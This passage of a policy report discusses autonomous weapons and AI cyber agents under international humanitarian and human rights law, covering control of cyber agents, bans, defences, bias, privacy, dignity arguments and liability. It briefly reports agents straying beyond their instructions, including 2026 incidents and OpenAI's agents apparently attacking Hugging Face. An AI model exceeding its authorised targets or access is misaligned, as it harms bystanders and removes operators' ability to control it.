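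It is less clear how autonomous agents would affect control. An agent that studied each network carefully might damage fewer bystanders' computers than NotPetya did. But its operators could have very little control over it, even if it had excellent control over the machines it had entered. For example, a government might want to disable a military headquarters, and its agent might shut down a hospital instead.

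*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) explains that attackers have a reason to let an agent make its own decisions, because messages to software hidden in an enemy network may alert the defenders. But if the agent stays silent, its operators may not learn of a mistake in time to correct it. An agent that runs on the victim's machines may also have to use a smaller, less capable model than the defenders use.

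Operators could insist on approving each damaging act, but this would slow the operation. If an agent is ready to damage 1,000 networks and an officer spends ten minutes reviewing each, the review takes about 167 hours. As with a swarm, the army would have to slow down, find more people or check less. *Cyber C2* (2024) argues that the pace of cyber operations makes autonomous decisions necessary at least at the lowest levels, and that this pace leaves less opportunity for strategic leadership.

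Agents therefore probably ease the trade-off most for attackers who don't care where the damage falls. A careful state would gain some speed but lose much of it to checking. It could limit an agent to named systems and a fixed period, much as an army can limit a munition's target, area and flight time. These limits would work only if the agent stayed within them, and the incidents of 2026 are a reason to test that thoroughly.

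### Whether a ban would work

Dubber and Lazar argue that states could not deal with the danger by banning military cyber agents. Offensive software is cheap compared with nuclear weapons, states can deny using it, and small states have much to gain from it. Inspection is also difficult, because a state that reveals the flaws its software exploits allows others to fix them. Code can also leak. After a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, other attackers quickly adopted them. Dubber and Lazar also fear that a ban would make defenders complacent.

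They make a strong case against relying on a ban alone, but a weaker one against having any prohibition. States could ban military cyber agents and still defend against them, just as people lock their doors even though murder is illegal. A ban could also be narrower, covering only certain behaviors such as automatic retaliation or self-copying without a reliable way to stop it. Inspectors would still struggle to verify compliance, but a state that wanted to keep control of its own agents would give up little by agreeing.

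Limiting access to the most capable models may help for a time. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China either already has models comparable to the leading American ones in cyber capability or will have them in slightly less than a year. If that is right, restrictions by American companies would give defenders months at most to prepare, and would help only if defenders used that time.

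### What defenders can do

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. AISI says defenders have already reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite research in which even modest improvements in detection sharply reduced attackers' chances of success.

The benefits may not reach the places that need them most. A large bank can buy the best tools and hire people to act on what they find, while a small waterworks may run old equipment that it cannot easily replace or switch off for repairs. An attacker needs to find only one waterworks whose defences are out of date. Access to models is also uneven. In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) urge the European Union to invest in AI defences and depend less on American models.

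Dubber and Lazar therefore recommend measures that would work even if an agent got in. Operators should divide their networks into separate parts and strictly control the connections between them. If a company splits 100 pumping stations into ten unconnected groups, an intruder in one group can reach only ten stations. An agent might try to enter all ten groups at once, so separation helps less if every group has the same weakness.

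Operators should also be able to run essential equipment by hand and keep records that do not depend on a computer network. Ukrainian workers restored electricity this way in 2015. Operators can do this without detecting the agent or knowing who sent it, and it works equally well against a simple worm. It requires equipment with manual controls and enough trained people to operate them. Dubber and Lazar note that security experts have long recommended many of these measures and that operators have often put them off, partly because of the cost. A utility that has automated its plant to save on staff would have to pay people to practise manual operation, even though it would not need them to do it in most years.

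## Human rights: life, equality, privacy and dignity

A border guard's armed drone or a sabotaged waterworks can kill people in peacetime, when the law of war does not apply but human rights law does. The main human rights rule on killing is Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, which forbids states to deprive anyone of life arbitrarily. States may not suspend this rule in any emergency, including war.

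### The ban on arbitrary killing

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2019) explains what "arbitrarily" means. According to the comment, a killing that national law permits can still be arbitrary if it is unjust, unnecessary or disproportionate. The committee is the expert body that interprets the Covenant, and its comments are influential but, unlike the Covenant, don't bind states.

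In one paragraph on autonomous weapons, the committee said that weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raised difficult legal and ethical questions. It concluded that states should not develop them and put them into operation, in war or peace, unless their use has been shown to conform with Article 6 and other international law.

This puts the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon, but it is not a ban. A navy could probably meet that burden for a ship's gun that fires only at missiles over open sea. An army that wanted to send a swarm into a town to hunt for people would have far more to prove. The committee did not say who should judge the proof, so in practice a state could clear its own weapon.

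The committee considers lethal force in war generally not arbitrary if it complies with the law of war. Indiscriminate attacks and failures to take precautions violate Article 6 as well as the law of war. Human rights law therefore changes little about whom an army may attack, but it adds duties of openness. The committee says states should generally disclose how they identify targets and whether they considered less harmful alternatives, and must investigate suspected violations. By that standard, Israel should publicly explain how its officers used Lavender, and the United States how a school in Minab became a target.

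The duty to investigate may already apply to an autonomous weapon. According to Global Issues' *AI* (2026), Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said in September 2026 that he was "horrified" by reports that Russia had allegedly killed three Ukrainians with fully autonomous drones the month before. In August, Al-Monitor (2026) had reported that experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people.

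### Why police face a stricter test

Outside armed conflict, police may use lethal force only as a last resort. The committee specifies that the threat of death or serious injury must be imminent, so police may not shoot an escaping prisoner who endangers nobody.

The requirement that a threat be imminent creates a difficulty that better sensors alone cannot remove. When an officer activates an autonomous weapon, the person it will later shoot may not yet be threatening anyone, so the officer cannot have judged that this person had to be shot. Either the software makes that judgement later or nobody does. The difficulty is smaller in war, because a commander may decide in advance to attack enemy soldiers as a group.

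### A sentry gun at a border

A gun tower on the border between two countries at peace could be set to fire at any warm, person-sized object that crosses a marked strip at night. If a man walked across carrying his daughter and the gun killed them both, the system would have worked as its operators had set it to. The killings would still be arbitrary, because crossing a border without permission does not threaten anyone's life. A human guard who fired under the same orders would also violate Article 6. This is misuse, so making the gun more reliable would not prevent it.

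On a wartime front line that civilians left long ago, the same profile might match mainly enemy soldiers, who are generally lawful targets. Using the gun against anyone who was surrendering or badly wounded would still be unlawful. It would be hard to tell from a heat sensor's readings whether a soldier was crawling forward to attack or back for help.

Engineers could make the peacetime gun broadcast a warning, wait ten seconds and fire only if its camera detected a raised rifle. That would come closer to meeting the police test, but a deaf traveller would not hear the warning, and a hunter might be aiming at a deer. Even an accurate detector could produce mostly false alarms, as in the earlier base-rate example, because hardly anyone who crosses a border is about to shoot.

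A tower armed only with a gun also has few alternatives to shooting, whereas human guards can negotiate, take cover or call for help. Guards sometimes justify a shooting by saying they feared for their lives, but nobody may kill a person merely to protect a steel tower. If the tower alerted guards instead of firing, the state would keep most of the benefit of surveillance without using an autonomous weapon.

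### A police drone above a crowd

The committee took a firmer line on protests in its *General Comment No. 37* of 2020. It said police must never use fully autonomous weapons that can apply lethal force to people at an assembly without meaningful human intervention, a rule quoted in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Christof Heyns and Maina Kiai, two UN special rapporteurs, argued in 2016 that officers at an assembly should stay personally in control of any release of force.

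A drone might be programmed to fire rubber bullets at anyone who throws something towards a police line. One protester throws a bottle at an officer, another throws clear a tear-gas canister that has landed beside a child, and a third tosses water to a friend. The movements may look much the same on camera, but only the first protester was attacking anyone, and even he may not have posed enough of a threat to justify shooting him. Human Rights Watch adds that peaceful protesters may wear helmets or carry mock weapons as part of their message, and that an attack by counter-protesters does not make the assembly itself violent.

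The rule in *General Comment No. 37* concerns lethal force, so it might not cover a drone that fires rubber bullets. But the UN Human Rights Committee had already said that police may use less-lethal weapons only when less harmful measures have failed or clearly will not work.

Türk went further on 13 November 2026, saying that any police use of autonomous weapons against people, lethal or not, would be unlawful, as Blick's *Volker Türk* reports. He reasoned that machines cannot keep reassessing, in context, whether force is necessary and whether a less harmful option exists.

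The hardest case for such an absolute rule is a gunman who is already shooting children in a school. An automatic gun in the ceiling might stop him before the police arrived, but it would have to distinguish him from a plain-clothes officer, or from a teacher who had just seized the gunman's rifle. The gun would need to be autonomous only if a remote officer did not have even three seconds to confirm the target, and the software would then have to make the most difficult judgement alone. Türk's rule therefore seems right for any system available now, but it depends on a claim about machines' abilities that could become outdated.

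Some of Human Rights Watch's claims about those abilities are too strong. A system can predict an emotion without feeling it, and existing software can often identify an angry message. Human Rights Watch nevertheless quotes the view that a system could not predict people's emotions or actions because it has no emotions itself. It argues more convincingly that people may act strangely when a machine confronts them, and software trained on encounters with human officers might classify their fear as a threat.

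### Unequal errors

The committee considers any killing based on discrimination, in law or in fact, to be arbitrary. Some discrimination would be deliberate, as when a ruler sets a weapon to target one ethnic group. A recognition system can also make more mistakes about some groups than others without anyone intending it.

Human Rights Watch cites a 2018 study of three commercial systems that guessed people's gender from their faces. Error rates never exceeded 0.8% for light-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women they were above 20% in one system and above 34% in the other two. One of the researchers helped retest the same companies' products the following year and found that errors on darker-skinned women had fallen sharply, although two other companies' products still did badly.

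Human Rights Watch infers that people of colour would run a greater risk from weapons that use AI. That is a reasonable worry, but the percentages are for classifying gender from clear portraits and should not be applied to weapons. A weapon might have to detect whether someone is armed, from a moving drone in poor light. A heat sensor is strongly affected by heavy clothing but may be little affected by skin colour.

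The harm also depends on the kind of error. If a weapon searching for one man's face fails to recognize him, he survives, but if it matches a stranger's face to his, the stranger may die. An error rate for guessing gender does not estimate how often either of these errors would occur.

Different groups may be at risk for different reasons. Facial recognition tends to work less well for women, but software trained on military records, in which most fighters are men, may learn to classify men as fighters. Young male civilians would then be in the most danger. The international relations scholar Enemark, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, mentions the idea of protecting children by programming weapons not to target small people, though this rule would not protect a tall boy of 14.

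Disability is especially hard to describe in a profile. Human Rights Watch points out that disabilities vary widely and can change over time, so they do not fit neatly into two categories. A man who cannot lift his arms may be unable to make the gesture that a weapon recognises as surrender, and a camera system may misclassify a crutch as a rifle.

A low overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a checkpoint system screens 10,000 harmless people, 9,000 from a majority and 1,000 from a minority. It wrongly flags nine people from the majority (0.1%) and ten from the minority (1%). The overall false-alarm rate is only 0.19%, but members of the minority are ten times as likely to be wrongly flagged as members of the majority.

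Engineers could check for this by testing each group separately, but an army may struggle to recruit enough volunteers from a population it is preparing to fight. To show with 95% confidence that the minority's false-alarm rate was below 0.1%, the engineers would need to screen about 3,000 of its members without a false alarm.

Soldiers and police officers are biased too. Human Rights Watch replies that people can learn to check their biases and that others can hold them accountable. Engineers who find a bias in software can correct every copy faster than an army can retrain 10,000 soldiers, but a bias they miss affects every copy. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep references to preventing and mitigating bias in the draft text under discussion at the UN. Equal error rates across groups would not make the border gun lawful.

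### The data needed to target people

Privacy International, a British campaign group, argues in its briefing *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that autonomous weapons depend on vast quantities of personal data for training, testing and use. The claim is much more accurate for weapons meant to find particular people, but it is too broad for autonomous weapons in general, since a munition that homes in on radar signals needs no personal data.

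An autonomous weapon with a target profile that fits any human shape needs little personal data, but it cannot distinguish a fighter from a civilian. To target one commander, the weapon might need his face, phone records and daily movements, plus enough data about his neighbours to tell him apart from them. Making the weapon more selective can therefore mean watching many people who will never be targets.

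Privacy International doubts that more data makes targeting more accurate, because large collections contain errors and bias. It cites the reporting on Lavender as a sign that extra data may produce more targets without improving accuracy. Human Rights Watch notes, for example, that phone mast data gives only an approximate location and does not show who is holding the phone. If a suspect lends his phone to his brother, the software may follow the brother.

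Under human rights law, a state may interfere with privacy only if the interference has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. Human Rights Watch argues that mass surveillance fails this test. Data protection laws tend to exempt national security and defence, and the EU's AI Act has a similar exclusion. The Covenant's right to privacy still applies, so Privacy International exaggerates when it calls the result a "regulatory vacuum". But people will find it difficult to enforce that right if they never learn that a military has their data.

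The data used to identify people in war can come from ordinary life. Privacy International reports that Ukraine identified Russian soldiers using Clearview AI, which collected images of faces from social media. The organization also warns that military technology tends to move into policing and border control, as surveillance drones have.

Surveillance can discourage people from protesting even if no weapon fires. Human Rights Watch says that the use of drones to record protesters is already widespread, including in France and Hong Kong. It cites the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that a tyrant could stay in power just by threatening automated violence. There is no direct evidence that autonomous weapons have this effect, but the reasoning is plausible because soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own people. Protesters would know that a ruler with 100,000 obedient drones did not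 face that risk.

### The dignity argument

Some people object to machines killing people even if the machines make no mistakes. Heyns raised this objection in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, when he was special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, and Human Rights Watch develops it in its 2025 report. The argument goes as follows:

1. Only an agent that can grasp what a human life is, and what its loss means, may decide to kill a person.
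2. A machine cannot grasp this.
3. Leaving the decision to a machine therefore wrongs the person it kills, even if a soldier could lawfully have killed the same person.

Heyns wrote that "machines lack morality and mortality" and should therefore not have power over life and death. He wanted a human to make any decision to use lethal force and to take responsibility for each life lost. Türk similarly said in his November statement that machines cannot understand the value of human life, according to Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*.

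The second premise is clearly true of a heat sensor or an image classifier. It might be less clearly true of future AI systems, although Human Rights Watch doubts that any machine could feel or replicate compassion. Most of the disagreement is about the first premise.

One objection is that a bomb does not understand what a life is either, yet few people think that a lawful air strike wrongs enemy soldiers for that reason. Supporters of the argument can reply that the bomb does not choose its target, because a person who understands what a life is has already done so. But a person also activates an autonomous weapon, and artillery crews often shell a trench without knowing who is in it. If the crew's decision respects the soldiers' dignity, it is not obvious why a decision to activate an autonomous weapon cannot respect it too.

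The best answer is that the artillery crew knows there are enemy soldiers in that trench today, while someone who launches a week-long search for anyone who fits a profile has made no decision about any particular people. This answer is convincing, but it no longer draws a sharp line between humans and machines. It depends on how much the person knew, as meaningful human control does. It also counts against some human decisions, because an officer who spent 20 seconds checking that a name on Lavender's list belonged to a man hardly considered what that man's life was worth.

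Heyns also gave a more practical reason, which is that delegating the decision removes a moment of deliberation in cases where one would have been feasible. Enemark notes that soldiers have sometimes shown mercy to enemies whom the rules allowed them to kill. A soldier who finds an enemy asleep may decide not to shoot, but a drone that attacks whatever fits its target profile would attack him anyway.

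Another objection is that victims may care more about surviving than about what kills them. Suppose that in a battle over a village, human soldiers would wrongly kill 30 civilians and autonomous weapons would wrongly kill 10. Most villagers, not knowing who would die, would probably prefer the machines. It seems strange to protect their dignity by choosing the option that kills 20 more of them.

Supporters of the dignity argument can answer that some ways of treating people are wrong even when they reduce the number of deaths, as many people think about torture. But the villagers would reject torture for themselves, while they might well accept the machines. The argument therefore gives a real reason against autonomous killing, but a large and well-proven saving of lives could outweigh it.

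### Whether machines could kill fewer civilians

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that such a saving is possible. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until it had confirmed its target. It would feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge, which have led soldiers to commit atrocities. Arkin is describing what future machines might achieve, and he thinks armies should use them only where they do better than people.

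Past accidents partly support his argument. The frightened crew of the Vincennes misread a display that was correct, and a machine would not have panicked. But fear and anger do not explain the strike on the school in Minab, which was reportedly caused by an old database record. They also do not explain killings that a government orders calmly, which would be easier with drones that carry out any order.

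Remotely operated drones also offer some of the benefit without autonomy, because the pilot is not in danger and can wait before firing. The pilot may still feel anger, but can judge the context. As Enemark puts it, sensing something shaped like a rifle does not involve judging who is carrying it and why.

Enemark also objects that Arkin's comparison uses soldiers' past conduct as the standard, although armies could train soldiers to behave better. Enemark adds that fewer unjust deaths in each incident might not mean fewer overall if autonomous weapons made wars more common, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect. For example, if the weapons cut wrongful civilian deaths in the average war by 40% but doubled the number of wars, total wrongful civilian deaths would rise by 20% (0.6 × 2 = 1.2).

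Researchers could test part of Arkin's case by giving soldiers and software the same realistic scenes, including people surrendering, armed civilians and friendly troops in captured vehicles, and counting the wrongful attacks by each. Independent testers would have to choose the scenes, and some scenes would have to differ from anything in the software's training data. The soldiers would need to be tired and under pressure, because that is when Arkin expects machines to do better. Including remote pilots as a third group would show how much of any improvement came from autonomy and how much from removing people from danger.

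If soldiers wrongly attacked in 2% of scenes and machines in 1%, the trial would need about 2,300 scenes for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers would then need logs from real operations to check whether the result held in war. Neither test would show whether governments with such weapons start more wars. Finding that out would take years of data from many countries. Without such evidence, Arkin's case is a reasonable hypothesis but not yet a reason to deploy these weapons against people.

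### When water, power or hospital care fails

An attack on infrastructure can threaten people's rights even if it doesn't target people directly. The UN Human Rights Committee interprets the duty to protect life under Article 6 as including measures, where necessary, to ensure that people can quickly get water, health care, electricity and sanitation. It also says that a state may violate Article 6 by failing to deal with a foreseeable threat to life, even if everyone survives. A separate treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, protects the rights to health and to an adequate standard of living.

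In war, attacking objects that civilians need to survive violates Article 6 as well as the law of war. Physical weapons do much of this damage. Türk said in June 2026 that long-range drones in Sudan had destroyed vital energy infrastructure and aid convoys, according to The Straits Times' *Robot weapons must not become ‘licence for atrocity crimes’: UN*. He did not say that the drones were autonomous. A cyberattack that cuts off a dialysis patient's electricity endangers the patient as much as a drone strike that does the same.

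Human rights law also covers peacetime cyberattacks, such as the one that disrupted British hospitals in 2017. In the committee's view, a state has duties to people abroad if its activities affect their right to life in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". The United States has long rejected the idea that the Covenant binds it outside its own territory. Even under the committee's test, a government that released an autonomous cyber agent might claim that it could not have foreseen which hospital the agent would disable. Accepting that excuse would give states the weakest duties when they use the least controllable weapons. The test should be met if the government could foresee that some hospital would lose its systems.

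The victims' own government must also take reasonable steps against foreseeable threats from criminals and other states, as long as the burden is not disproportionate. After the attacks in Ukraine and Poland, a cyberattack on a heating plant in winter is foreseeable. A government that lets a plant serving 50,000 people operate without tested backups or manual controls may therefore be failing in its duty to protect them. How much it must spend is less clear. A hospital needs a backup generator, but a second control system for every village pump might be too great a burden.

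## Who answers for an unlawful killing

A court can try a soldier who murders a prisoner, but when an autonomous weapon kills someone the law protects, many people may have contributed to the death without any of them choosing it. A *responsibility gap* is a wrongful harm for which no one can fairly be blamed. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument that autonomous weapons would create one.

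### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft with advanced AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft may simply have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot would face trial for this, but Sparrow thought that nobody could fairly stand trial for what the aircraft did:

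1. In a just war, someone must be answerable for each wrongful death.
2. The programmers neither intended nor foresaw the killing, because the aircraft learns and makes its own choices.
3. The commander who sent the aircraft could not predict or control those choices.
4. The aircraft cannot answer for them, because nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.
5. Armies should therefore not use such weapons.

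Sparrow based the first premise on respect for the enemy. He argued that to kill people without anyone accepting responsibility is to treat them like vermin, and that their relatives deserve to know who was responsible and why. He accepted that nobody is to blame for some accidents in war, and objected only to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame.

One reply is that the responsible party need not be an individual. A state can explain a death, accept responsibility and pay compensation. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) also points out that the law has never judged a weapon by whether an individual can answer for its violations. Saving many lives might also outweigh the lack of a culprit, as it might outweigh the dignity argument.

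The second premise sets too high a standard of foresight for holding programmers responsible. A company that sells a learning weapon knows that the weapon may do things nobody has tested, even if it cannot predict which. Sparrow answered that a maker who discloses this risk passes responsibility to whoever uses the weapon anyway. But that only transfers responsibility to the commander.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens challenge the third premise. They propose "blank check" responsibility, under which a sufficiently senior person agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. This would reduce the unfairness that worried Sparrow, since the person would have volunteered. It could justify making that person resign, but it is a poor basis for prison, because agreeing to take the blame does not make someone guilty.

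The fourth premise depends on what punishment is for. Sparrow thought punishment requires a being that can suffer. Gabriel Hallevy, in a book Crootof cites, argues that the law could punish robots much as it punishes corporations. A corporation does not suffer, but a fine gives its directors a reason to change how they run it. Fining a munition would only cost its owner money, so the state could fine the owner directly.

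The 2017 article *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* raises the deeper objection that it is incoherent to say a weapon makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers is a good answer. Children can choose whom to shoot without being fully responsible, and the adults who sent them do not fully control the choice. But the comparison also helps his critics, because few people would excuse those adults.

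Sparrow conceded that the autonomous weapons of his day were like artillery, whose users accept that shells may land in the wrong place. His argument therefore has little bearing on a munition with a fixed target profile. Even with such a simple weapon, the law can leave no one criminally responsible for an unlawful killing, because guilt depends on what people knew and intended.

### Guilt, liability and state responsibility

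The same death can raise three separate legal questions:

| | Criminal guilt | Civil liability | State responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | A person | Usually a person or company | A state |
| What the accuser must show | For a war crime, usually intent or recklessness | Carelessness or a defect, or under strict liability only that the activity caused the harm | A breach of international law by someone acting for the state |
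| What follows | Punishment | Compensation | Reparation, such as compensation or an apology |

After an unlawful killing in war, someone may owe compensation even if no one has committed a crime. Rethinking SLIC, a legal blog, notes that civil claims and claims against states do not require the guilty state of mind that criminal law does. Similarly, if a car's brakes fail without warning and the car kills a pedestrian, the driver has committed no crime, but the manufacturer may still owe the family money.

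### A bus that matched the profile

Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition at tanks on a country road. Lawyers have approved the target profile, engineers have tested it, and a camera drone saw no civilians in the area 20 minutes earlier. But the tanks have left, and the munition instead destroys a bus whose heat, size and speed match the profile, killing 30 passengers.

To convict the operator of a war crime, a prosecutor would have to show that the operator acted wilfully. Crootof explains that this usually means intent or recklessness. An ICRC commentary describes recklessness as accepting that a result may happen without being certain that it will. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court seems stricter, requiring that the accused meant to cause the result or knew it would happen "in the ordinary course of events". This operator meant to hit tanks and had reason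 to think the road was clear, so the charge fails.

A prosecution might succeed if the operator had watched refugee buses enter the area and launched the weapon anyway. Deliberate misuse is even easier to prosecute. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* draws on work by the lawyer Neha Jain to point out that the law already has doctrines for people who direct others to commit crimes. Those doctrines could apply to an officer who sets a weapon to hunt buses, but they do not make an honest mistake a crime.

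A general may know more than the operator about the risk of such accidents. Suppose tests showed that one launch in 200 hits a civilian vehicle. An operator who launches one munition can reasonably expect it to hit no civilians, but a general who authorises 1,000 launches should expect about five such strikes and has a 99% chance of at least one. The general therefore cannot credibly claim that nobody could have foreseen the deaths. That knowledge does not make the general a criminal, since lawyers might treat these errors like other expected civilian harm, which is unlawful only if excessive.

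### Command responsibility

A commander who orders an unlawful attack is directly guilty. Under the doctrine of *command responsibility*, a commander can also be guilty of failing to deal with crimes by subordinates. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces its modern form to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. A prosecutor generally has to prove four things:

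- A subordinate committed a crime or was about to.
- The commander had effective control over the subordinate.
- The commander knew of the crime or had reason to know.
- The commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.

In the bus case, the claim fails at the first step because the operator committed no crime, and Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that a robot cannot commit one because it has no criminal state of mind. Spadaro, in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, adds that the doctrine concerns a relationship between people, which differs from control over a weapon. For example, a commander can control a soldier through discipline, which would have no effect on a munition.

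The knowledge requirement is also hard to meet. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a commander has reason to know of a crime only after receiving information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry". Human Rights Watch asked whether one robot's past violation would count as a warning about others of the same model. It should if they share software and a target profile. If a munition of this type had hit a bus the week before, launching another in similar conditions might itself be reckless, in which case the prosecutor would not need to rely on command responsibility.

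Some writers would hold commanders criminally liable for deploying these weapons negligently. Crootof objects that fatal mistakes are so common in war that this would make every commander a war criminal, and prosecutors would have to choose on political grounds whom to charge. Her objection is convincing for ordinary carelessness but weaker for gross negligence, such as sending a weapon with untested target recognition into a crowded town. Some national laws already go further than international law. Crootof notes that Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecution for war crimes committed negligently, and that American military law punishes culpably negligent killing. A national court might therefore convict a commander whom an international court would acquit, if the commander's own government chose to prosecute.

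### The manufacturer and the state

The manufacturer's engineers, too, would be guilty of a war crime only if they had acted wilfully. A civil claim is more promising because the families would need to prove only negligence or a defect. They would have to show, for example, that a competent company would have discovered that the munition confused buses with tanks. The company might reply that it had warned the army about this, or that the army had written the profile. To disprove this, the families would need test records that only the company and the army have.

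The claim against the state is the simplest in principle. Crootof argues that a weapon's actions legally count as the acts of the state that fields it, whether the weapon is compared to a rifle or a soldier. The families would not have to prove anyone's intent, but they would need to show a breach of international law. If the crew could easily have checked the road again before launch, the state may have broken its duty of precaution even though nobody committed a crime. If the crew did everything feasible, the state will say the attack was lawful.

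The families may also have nowhere to bring their claim. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states, and only if they consent. In 2016, 72 of the UN's 193 members had given general consent to its jurisdiction, but China, France, Russia and the United States had not. In national courts, states enjoy "near blanket immunity" from civil claims over wartime losses, according to *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024), which argues that this immunity comes from policy rather than legal doctrine.

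State responsibility can bring victims' families compensation without anyone being convicted, but the process can be slow and depend on a government willing to sue on their behalf. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, in 1988, Iran sued the United States, which agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million but never admitted fault.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

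When it is legally unclear who is responsible for an unlawful killing, an army may still blame someone. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes how people blame an operator who had little control over an automated system. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

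One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators turned off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and within two weeks the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. But a valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water remained. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters where the accident began. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that blaming them distracted attention from the people who designed and managed the plant.

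The Patriot officer whom an Army inquiry wanted to reprimand in 2003 was in a similar position, since the crews had followed their training.

Rules that require human approval could make this worse. An army could have one officer approve every attack by a fast-moving swarm, and then blame that officer if a drone hit a bus. Enemark calls such a person a "predesignated scapegoat" and warns that the real cause of the wrongdoing would go unaddressed. The commander who set the pace of the attacks would be a better defendant.

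Operators can also misuse this argument to escape blame. An officer who had an hour to study a clear picture of the bus but did not look at it deserves blame. A court should therefore ask what the officer could have known, whether there was time to act on it, and whether superiors would have accepted a refusal. These questions resemble the tracing condition for meaningful human control, which requires a person who understood both the weapon and their own responsibility for it.

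### Paying without proof of fault

Victims need a remedy as well as a conviction, and human rights law entitles them to an effective one when a state has violated their rights. The forms of remedy listed in UN principles of 2005 include compensation, rehabilitation and guarantees that the violation will not happen again. A remedy should also include an explanation to families of what happened. The families of the children killed in Minab were still waiting for the Pentagon's findings in late October 2026.

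Crootof proposes that states should be liable for "war torts", serious violations of the law of war for which a state owes compensation even if no individual is guilty. For autonomous weapons, this liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless. She argues that carelessness would be nearly impossible to prove with weapons this complex, and that strict liability suits activities that remain dangerous however carefully people carry them out.

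Strict liability would also give armies a reason to use the weapons less. At an error rate of one in 200 launches, an army that launches 100 munitions a year should expect one accident every two years, and an army that launches 10,000 should expect 50 a year. A careful army would have to pay for all of these accidents under strict liability, but for none of them if it were liable only for carelessness.

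A rich state might treat these payments as an ordinary cost of war, so Crootof would keep criminal punishment for wilful violations and let the same act count as both a war crime and a war tort. She suggests a special tribunal, with independent representatives who could sue on behalf of victims.

States might not agree to any of this. Crootof acknowledges that they have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for environmental damage and that few have entered into force. She expects that without war torts, public anger after a disaster would lead courts to stretch criminal law, which states should like even less. Her own account of Flight 655 suggests otherwise, since the disaster caused an outcry but the US Navy publicly punished nobody. A powerful state may reasonably expect to avoid both tort and criminal liability.

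The 2016 proposal covers only violations of the law of war, so the bus passengers' families might still have to argue about whether the launch was lawful. And because strict liability would apply only to autonomous weapons, an army could save money by claiming that a pilot had chosen the target. Crootof's later proposal, in an article also called *War Torts* (2022), would remove both problems by making states pay for civilian harm from any weapon, whether or not the act was lawful.

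*War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Donilon, Hathaway and Squires, 2026) suggests a compensation plan modelled on one the United States created for civilian contractors during the Second World War. Such a plan could pay the bus passengers' families without a finding that anyone broke the law. The families would not learn from the plan alone why the bus was hit, and a state would have to choose to set it up.

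### When only the attacker has the log

The best evidence about the bus would be the munition's log, which belongs to the army that launched it. Crootof notes that prosecutions of superiors often depend on a state handing over its own military evidence, whatever the weapon. Autonomy makes this dependence worse because it removes the human gunner, who could have testified against a commander.

Courts could draw conclusions from missing evidence. In some civil cases, judges already presume negligence from the injury itself if there is no evidence of how the defendant behaved. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, brought after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the area. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known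 about them and was responsible for failing to warn the ships.

A treaty could also make logs harder to falsify. On the day of each attack, the army would deposit a short digital fingerprint, computed from the log, with a neutral body. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the attack, but a log changed later would no longer match it. The army could still withhold the log, so a court would need the power to assume that a withheld log contained something damaging.

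### Why cyber agents are harder to attribute

The wreckage beside the bus may identify the munition's owner. If an autonomous cyber agent erases a hospital's records, however, investigators have to link the code to particular computers, the computers to particular people, and those people to a government. If they are 90% sure of each link, and the links are independent, they are only about 73% sure of all three. That might be enough for a civil claim that requires a fact to be more likely than not, but not for a criminal conviction.

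An AI agent could make every step of tracing an attack harder. It might attack from hijacked computers in other countries and use different tools on each network, so investigators would find fewer traces linking the attacks. Investigators also consider who would benefit from an attack, but an agent that strays from its instructions may hit a target its owner never wanted to attack. Even the owner may not know what happened. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to find that its own agents were probably responsible.

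Once the people behind an agent are identified, a state's responsibility depends on its relationship to them. A state answers for its soldiers even when they exceed their orders, so it should also answer for an agent that its military releases. It generally answers for private hackers only if it instructed, directed or controlled what they did. Crootof thinks the law on such groups is unsettled for reasons that have little to do with autonomy. But autonomy gives a government another excuse. If it told a group to "disrupt the enemy's economy" and the group's agent chose to attack a hospital, the government could say that it never directed that attack. Accepting this excuse would encourage governments to give vague orders, so courts should ask whether the government directed the agent's release.

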